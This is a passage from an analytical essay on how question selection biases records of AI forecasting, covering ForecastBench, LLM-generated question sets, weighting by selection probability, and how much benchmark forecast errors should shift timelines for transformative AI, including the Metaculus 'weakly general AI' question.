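A representative set needs a different approach, because people who pick questions one at a time bring in their own preferences. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) generated many of the questions in *ForecastBench* automatically from five databases, using fixed templates. One template asks whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The computer fills in the country, so the choice doesn't depend on which countries someone finds interesting that month. Each question comes with several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

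In 2024 the resulting question bank held 4,207 database questions and 1,741 questions from four forecasting platforms. Every two weeks the system drew 1,000 questions, aiming for equal numbers from each source. Half of the 1,000 were pairs of simpler questions.

People still chose the databases and wrote the templates. A database also covers only what some organisation counts regularly, and 3,150 of the 4,207 questions came from a single database of political violence and protest. Among the platform questions, Karger and colleagues preferred heavily traded ones because they tend to be of higher quality. Their sample therefore reflects both what the platforms' question writers chose to ask and what traders chose to trade on.

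Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write questions on a wider range of events. They started with 2,500 texts: 2,000 recent news articles and one explanation of a revenue forecast for each of 500 large American companies. For each text, a model searched the web and proposed up to seven questions, and another model added resolution rules. Other models then rated every question on quality, clarity and whether a machine could resolve it. The team kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts.

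This system avoids two of the problems described earlier. It wrote the questions in autumn 2025, before the events, so it could not build them around known outcomes. It also resolved them in January 2026, after every deadline had passed, which rules out early-resolution bias. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four wrong.

The source texts still determine what the questions are about. Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which is AI. The set has 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 84 on hurricanes and other extreme weather. The researchers acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. They aim for the questions to be representative, by which they mean that answering them should take the same skills as real forecasting work. A set can meet that aim without matching the mix of subjects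 that people want to forecast.

Drawing questions from news articles also affects how often the answer is YES. Articles often report that a large institution plans to do something, which leads to a question about whether it will happen within three months. Bosse and colleagues found that the answer was almost always NO, because such institutions are slow. Across the whole set, 29% of the events happened, while the AI systems gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. These systems may expect too much change in general, or they may have failed to allow for how many questions were about official plans. Anyone using this gap to correct forecasts on other subjects would need to know which explanation is right.

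### Weighting the scored questions

If a question set is not representative but the selection probabilities are known, the errors can be weighted to make up for it. Survey researchers do this when some people are more likely than others to end up in their sample. Each scored question gets a weight of 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is its selection probability, and the weighted mean error is

Σ(eᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

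with both sums running over the scored questions. A question that had a 10% chance of being scored counts ten times, because it stands in for about ten possible questions like it.

The invented example used earlier to explain the covariance identity had 300 possible questions of each of three kinds. The weights undo the bias in its record:

| Kind | Error (years) | Selection probability | Scored questions | Weight of each | Total weight |
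|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.6 | 180 | 1.67 | 300 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The unweighted mean was +0.5 years. With the weights, every kind counts equally and the mean is 0, which is correct.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few questions now account for much of the total weight. If individual errors are independent and equally variable, a weighted mean is as precise as an unweighted mean of (Σw)² / Σw² questions, where w is each question's weight. Here, the weighted mean of 270 questions is as precise as an unweighted mean of 162.

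ForecastBench suits this method because a computer draws its questions, so anyone who knows the procedure can work out each question's chance of selection. Suppose it drew 50 questions at random from the 3,150 in the conflict database and 50 from the 166 in FRED, a database of economic statistics. Each conflict question would have a 1.6% chance of selection and each economic question a 30% chance, so a conflict question should get about 19 times the weight. This would restore the mix in the question bank, where conflict questions far outnumber economic ones. Researchers would still need other grounds for deciding whether that mix is worth restoring.

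Nobody knows the selection probabilities on a platform like Metaculus, but a researcher could estimate them for a narrower population, such as the benchmarks reported in one year. The researcher would group the benchmarks by age and subject, then count the share of each group that had a scored question. Weights based on these shares would correct for differences between groups. Within each group, the researcher would still have to assume that selection is unrelated to forecast error. If question writers tend to pick benchmarks where a surprise is coming, the bias remains.

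Weighting can't correct for a kind of question that has no chance of being scored, because no question in the record can represent it. In another version of the invented example, the selection probabilities for kinds A, B and C were 0.3, 0.6 and 0, and the unweighted mean was 0, which happened to be correct. Weighting restored the balance between A and B, but C was still missing, and the mean moved from the correct value to +0.25 years.

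For the same reason, it can't correct early-resolution bias. In the earlier example of 100 milestones with perfect forecasts, the scored milestones all get the same weight, so the mean error stays at a misleading +8.6 years.

A question about the date of transformative AI is unresolved, like the pending milestones in that example. Deadline questions about it can resolve sooner, but any that resolve before the event must resolve NO, so their signed errors can't be positive. Weighting could make economic questions count for more and benchmark questions for less, but it can't make up for an error that nobody has observed. Applying even a perfectly weighted record to transformative AI therefore still requires the transfer assumption.

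## What the records imply for forecasts of transformative AI

Eight records bear on whether forecasters expect AI progress too late or too soon. The last column of this table gives the most plausible way the choice of questions affected each result.

| Record | Who chose the questions | Kind of question | Resolved or scored | Direction of error | Likely effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
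| Metaculus AI questions, 2021 | Users and moderators | Dates, deadlines, quantities | 64 of 259 | Faster than forecast on resolved dates, slower on deadlines | Early resolution made date forecasts look too cautious |
| Metaculus tournament | Metaculus, for Open Philanthropy | Quantities on fixed dates | 69 of 111 | Faster on benchmarks, slower on computing power and publications | The mix of subjects decided the sign of the average |
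| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | The organisers, after interviews with researchers | 32 narrow tasks | All, in 2023 | Near zero overall, faster on language, slower on games | Opposite errors cancelled |
| Steinhardt's contest | Steinhardt's research group | Benchmark scores on fixed dates | First two of four years | Mostly faster | Low starting scores left more room for underestimates |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | Many subjects, including benchmarks | 38 of 172, four on AI benchmarks | Much faster on AI | Two tests were the same as Steinhardt's |
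| AI Digest survey for 2025 | AI Digest | Benchmarks, risk levels, revenue, opinion | 10 of 11 | Somewhat faster on benchmarks, much faster on revenue | Two benchmarks decided the sign |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly events from 2027 to 2040 | Few | Faster on the benchmarks checked so far | Overestimates can't show up yet |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Quantities in one scenario | Predictions for 2025 | Slower | All describe one fast future |

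None of these records uses questions drawn at random from a defined population of AI developments. Their horizons are also short compared with those of transformative AI forecasts, which often reach decades ahead. The longest horizon anyone has scored on a whole question set is six and a half years, for the 2016 survey, and many of the Metaculus questions ran for only a few months.

The records are most consistent on benchmarks. In five of the eight records, scores rose faster than most forecasters expected, though *AI 2027* overestimated progress on software engineering. The records differ on economic measures. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament somewhat overestimated the economic indicators, while those in the AI Digest survey greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

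### Reasons to move the forecast earlier

Some people already generalize from the benchmark errors to AI as a whole. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, leaving safety measures behind.

Errors in benchmark forecasts would justify expecting similar errors in forecasts of transformative AI if both had a common cause. Benchmark scores and the date when AI could do most paid work both depend on how much computing power developers buy, how quickly they improve their methods and how many people work on the problem. A forecaster who underestimates growth in these inputs will predict benchmark scores for next year that are too low and will also expect large economic effects too late. Her benchmark errors would then be early evidence that her date for transformative AI, which nobody can check yet,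 is also too late.

Broad forecasts have moved earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus community's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This shift is useful evidence because it concerns something much closer to transformative AI, and because we can observe it before the question resolves.

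A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. If she expects to raise her probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, she should raise it now. Over many questions, her upward and downward revisions should average zero. Her median arrival date should drift later as long as transformative AI has not arrived. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, for example, the median moves one year later for each year that passes without it. A median that moved 37 years earlier in about six years went strongly against this drift, which suggests that the 2020 forecast was too late.

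But one large surprise could account for most of that change. Forecasters who did not foresee how capable language models would become had to revise all their forecasts at once, and they may not be making the same mistake now. Some broad forecasts also moved the other way. Researchers surveyed in 2022 put the automation of all occupations 26 years later than those surveyed in 2016 had. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, moved his AGI estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

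Incentives could lead forecasters to predict too late a date for transformative AI. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* considers a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who correctly says yes wins a prize that hardly matters because they are now very rich, while one who correctly says no gets the money when it is still worth having. Forecasters who care about the prize therefore have a reason to understate the chance. Impatience for an early reward, which Hoga and Lehmann suspected on ordinary deadline questions, has the opposite effect. The sizes of both effects are unknown for transformative AI.

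A review of futurists' predictions by the programmer Dan Luu, which Sempere quotes, gives a more general reason to study old errors. Luu found that poor predictors seldom examined their past mistakes seriously, while the relatively accurate ones tended to learn from theirs. But the accurate predictors also knew their subjects in depth. Working out why a forecast of a test score was too low is closer to their approach than multiplying the next forecast by a ratio.

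### Reasons to doubt that the errors carry over

Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first appearance of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Benchmarks concern the first stage, while transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition requires the last. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity.

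Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 15 years, with 5 years until the necessary capability exists and 10 more until it changes the economy. If capabilities arrive in 0.6 of the forecast time and deployment takes as long as she expected, the total is

0.6 × 5 + 10 = 13 years

Applying 0.6 to the whole forecast would give 9 years. If deployment instead took 12 years, the total would be 15, as she originally forecast, even though she had misjudged the pace of capabilities.

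Deployment could also go faster than she expects. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. Revenue at the leading AI companies has also exceeded the forecasts. But people can use and pay for a product long before it raises output across an economy, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

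Forecasters on Metaculus don't equate AGI with a tenfold acceleration of growth. In late October 2026, their median for the world's average annual GDP growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, with half the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. World growth has usually been about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30%. The same community expected only 39.7% of Americans to be employed five years after AGI, which would be an enormous change to the labour market. Only 35 people had answered the growth question and 28 the employment question, but on these forecasts, whether AGI counts as transformative depends heavily on whether the definition uses growth or employment.

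In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts were too low only on the benchmarks. If forecasters had simply underrated the pace of AI, their forecasts would probably have been too low on most measures of it. The overestimates had partly separate causes, so they don't rule out a common error about capabilities, but they count against applying one ratio to everything connected with AI.

The forecast horizon may matter as much as the subject. Sempere suggests that people who practise on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than they expect, and that this lesson could mislead them about longer periods. He compares this to the saying that people overestimate what they can do in a week and underestimate what they can do in a decade. If AI forecasts followed that pattern, milestones would arrive later than predicted on short-range questions and earlier than predicted on long-range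 ones. Forecasters who learned from the short-range record would then push their long-range forecasts later when they should move them earlier.

Sempere also explains how scoring can reward a habit that eventually fails. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it will take 50 years to happen, and until then someone who always says 0% will have a better score than someone who correctly says 2%. After 20 years, there is a 67% chance that the forecaster who says 0% is ahead. Likewise, a good record from years of gradual change is weak evidence of how well someone would forecast a sudden change.

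The little evidence on long-range forecasts is mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions in one large study declined towards chance five years out. In a later study, experts who predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere says "isn't terrible". The score alone doesn't prove much skill. If one event in 13 happened, forecasting that frequency every time would also score 0.07.

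In 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no record can establish anyone's skill at estimating the risk of extinction from AI, because no similar event has occurred. They say a record is a good guide to the extent that the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one. An excellent record of forecasting elections, for example, would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

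They add that rare events make skill almost impossible to measure. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better, and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

That second argument applies more to extinction than to the date of transformative AI. A forecaster whose median date is 15 years away is not describing a rare event, although the same problem arises if she wants to know whether the chance of transformative AI next year is 1% or 0.1%. The argument about similarity applies to both, since transformative AI has at most a few distant precedents, such as the industrial revolution.

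Narayanan and Kapoor accept a good record of predicting AI milestones as evidence that a forecaster will predict other milestones well, but they question what the milestones mean. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to matter much for policy, since exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

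Some direct evidence, though only from AI forecasters, suggests that skill can fail to carry over to a new type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that these systems now match or beat the best humans on standard questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, they did significantly worse. They may have misunderstood the format, a mistake human forecasters might not make.

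Good human forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere notes that his group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change than the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. Both groups had strong records on short-term questions, so choosing the people with the best records does not settle which long-range forecast to believe.

These arguments weaken the case for applying the benchmark error in full, but they don't justify ignoring it. A forecaster who leaves her date unchanged assumes that benchmark errors are no evidence of her error on the broader question. A reader made a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if forecasts of extinction are as unreliable as they say.

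### What selection does to a correction

Suppose benchmark milestones have arrived in 0.6 of the forecast time, and someone then finds that this figure comes from a badly selected set of questions. The finding removes one argument against the uncorrected forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

The ratio for a fair sample of benchmarks could differ from 0.6 in either direction. If the record contained mostly new tests with low scores, the fair ratio might be 0.8, and the correction should be smaller. If question writers had avoided the subjects on which AI surprised people most, the fair ratio might be 0.4, and the correction should be larger. If the record counted early arrivals and left out pending milestones, the fair ratio could be above 1, and the forecast should move later.

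Selection also affects the record of AGI predictions, but in the opposite direction from early-resolution bias on milestones. Every past prediction of AGI whose date has arrived was too early, because AGI does not yet exist. A prediction that was too late can't be identified until AGI arrives, so the failures known today would all be too early even if the forecasters had no bias.

Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions, which found a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whatever the year. They caution that the data set was limited. If the tendency is real, it is a reason to distrust a 15-year forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast should be longer or shorter, because a forecaster who always says 15 years will be much too early for a long time and eventually too late.

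Better weights, such as those based on estimated selection probabilities, could bring the measured ratio for benchmarks closer to the fair one. How much of that ratio applies to transformative AI would still be a separate question.

### Applying part of the error

A forecaster who is unsure about the transfer assumption can apply part of the correction. Let m be the median forecast in years, r the ratio of actual to forecast waiting time on benchmark milestones, and λ the share of the error that carries over. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected median is

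log m + λ log r

which is the same as m × r^λ. If λ is 0, the forecast stays as it is. If λ is 1, it shrinks by the full ratio.

For a forecast of 15 years and a ratio of 0.6, full transfer gives 15 × 0.6 = 9 years. With one-quarter transfer, the corrected median is

15 × 0.6^0.25 = 15 × 0.88 = 13.2 years

The value of λ has a simple interpretation. Suppose the benchmark error is the sum of two parts on the log scale. One is a misjudgement of the general pace of AI, which also affects the forecast of transformative AI in full. The other is peculiar to benchmarks, for example because developers work directly on raising test scores. If both parts were expected to be zero before anyone saw the record, and both follow bell curves, the best estimate of λ is

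λ = V_pace / (V_pace + V_bench)

where V_pace and V_bench are the variances of the two parts. If they are equally variable, half of the observed error should carry over. If the part peculiar to benchmarks has three times the variance, one quarter should. A larger record of benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because an error that affects all benchmarks does not average out.

Nobody has measured these variances, so one quarter is only an illustration. It happens to be close to the λ of 0.28 implied by the example with separate stages, where correcting 5 of the 15 years gave 13 years.

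The table applies different values of λ to the same forecast. The chances of arrival within ten years rest on the assumption that the waiting time follows a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.

| Share transferred (λ) | Corrected median (years) | Chance within 10 years | When this would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17.0 | 22% | Short-range and long-range errors tend to have opposite signs |
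| 0 | 15.0 | 28% | Benchmark errors reveal nothing about the target |
| 0.25 | 13.2 | 34% | Most of the error is peculiar to benchmarks |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 41% | Half of the error is about the general pace |
| 1 | 9.0 | 56% | The whole error applies to the target |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 70% | The error is larger for broad forecasts than for benchmarks |

λ could be above 1. If AI systems speed up AI research, an underestimate of the pace could compound over a longer period.

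The choice of questions affects r in the same formula. Suppose the forecaster uses λ = 0.25 but learns that the fair ratio for benchmarks could be from 0.4 to 1.2. Her corrected median could then be between 11.9 and 15.7 years. This range is fairly narrow because she applies only a quarter of the error. With full transfer (λ = 1), it would be 6 to 18 years.

#### A wider forecast

Replacing 15 years with 13.2 treats λ as known. A forecaster who is unsure of it should also widen her range. With the bell curve used in the table and a median of 13.2 years, 80% of the probability lies between 5.4 and 32 years. Now suppose λ is itself uncertain, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. That gives some weight to no transfer, full transfer and a reversed correction. The variances add on the log scale:

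total variance = (log 2)² + (0.5 × log 0.6)²

The 80% range grows only slightly, to between 5.1 and 34 years, because the original forecast was already so uncertain that doubts about a ratio of 0.6 add little.

A more serious problem is that the forecaster's own range may be too narrow. She may have misjudged things that no benchmark measures, such as how fast companies reorganise or how governments respond. If her range leaves out such errors, and they could plausibly add another factor of 2 of uncertainty (again as a standard deviation), the 80% range widens to 3.6 to 48 years, while the median stays at 13.2. In this example, the lack of evidence about economic effects affects the forecast much more than the choice between 15 and 13.2 years does.

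The correction should also depend on what the forecast already takes into account. Someone who made a 15-year forecast this year may already have allowed for the recent benchmark results. If she can list her reasons, she would do better to update them one by one. For example, if she assumed AI would pass a certain test in 2030 and it has already passed, she needs a new date for that step but can keep her estimate of how long deployment takes.

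### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) defines weakly general AI by a chosen set of tests, although the term sounds much closer to transformative AI than a single benchmark does. One system has to pass a conversation test of the kind Alan Turing proposed, resolve ambiguous sentences that require common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. About 1,800 people had answered the question by October 2026.

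According to the question's background, expert surveys had given a very wide range of dates for general AI. In one survey, the middle half of the probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Metaculus hoped to narrow such ranges considerably. In October 2026 the middle half of its forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, a span of about three years. Some of that precision must come from asking about a narrower event. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that platforms in general need questions with criteria that someone can check, and that these criteria are usually easier to meet than broader ideas of AGI, so the forecasts are likely to be earlier.

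A question that bundles several tests resolves only when the last one is passed. If each of the four had an 80% chance of being passed by some date and the results were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 41%. If the results were perfectly correlated, it would be 80%. Requiring a single unified system could add further delay, since developers may have no reason to train their best language model on an old Atari game. The question could stay open because nobody has tried, as with Angry Birds in the 2016 survey.

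The median has moved back and forth:

| Date of the forecast | Median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 21 October 2027 | about 32 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

The forecast date shifted later by 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026, then earlier by almost 12 months over the next three months. Someone who had seen only one of these changes would have described a clear trend.

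These swings are large compared with the corrections people might apply. In August 2025 the median was 596 days away. Full transfer of a 0.6 ratio would have moved it to 24 August 2026. One-quarter transfer would have moved it to 6 February 2027, only 72 days before the original date.

The question was still open in late October 2026, which is slight evidence about those corrections. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles of the August 2025 forecast gives a 41% chance that the event would have happened by then. Shortening every wait to 0.6 of its length raises this to 52%. The chance of no arrival was therefore 59% on the original forecast and 48% on the fully corrected one, a ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the original, which is far too small to decide between them.

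The latest median is also hard to interpret because the forecast's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, was already more than a month in the past. The community had therefore placed over a quarter of its probability on dates that had gone by. Some forecasters may have believed that a system had met the criteria but that Metaculus had not yet resolved the question. Others may not have updated their answers. If the event had not happened, that probability should move to later dates. Linear interpolation between the quartiles then puts the median around November 2028 instead of September 2027.

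Metaculus asks separately about the first "general" AI system, for which the median in October 2026 was 8 November 2030. The three-year gap between the two medians comes from the choice of criteria, since the platform was forecasting the same technology on the same day. If the weaker question resolves in 2027, it will add one more error to the record, but that error will be measured on four tests chosen in 2020, which don't show whether the economy is about to grow ten times faster.
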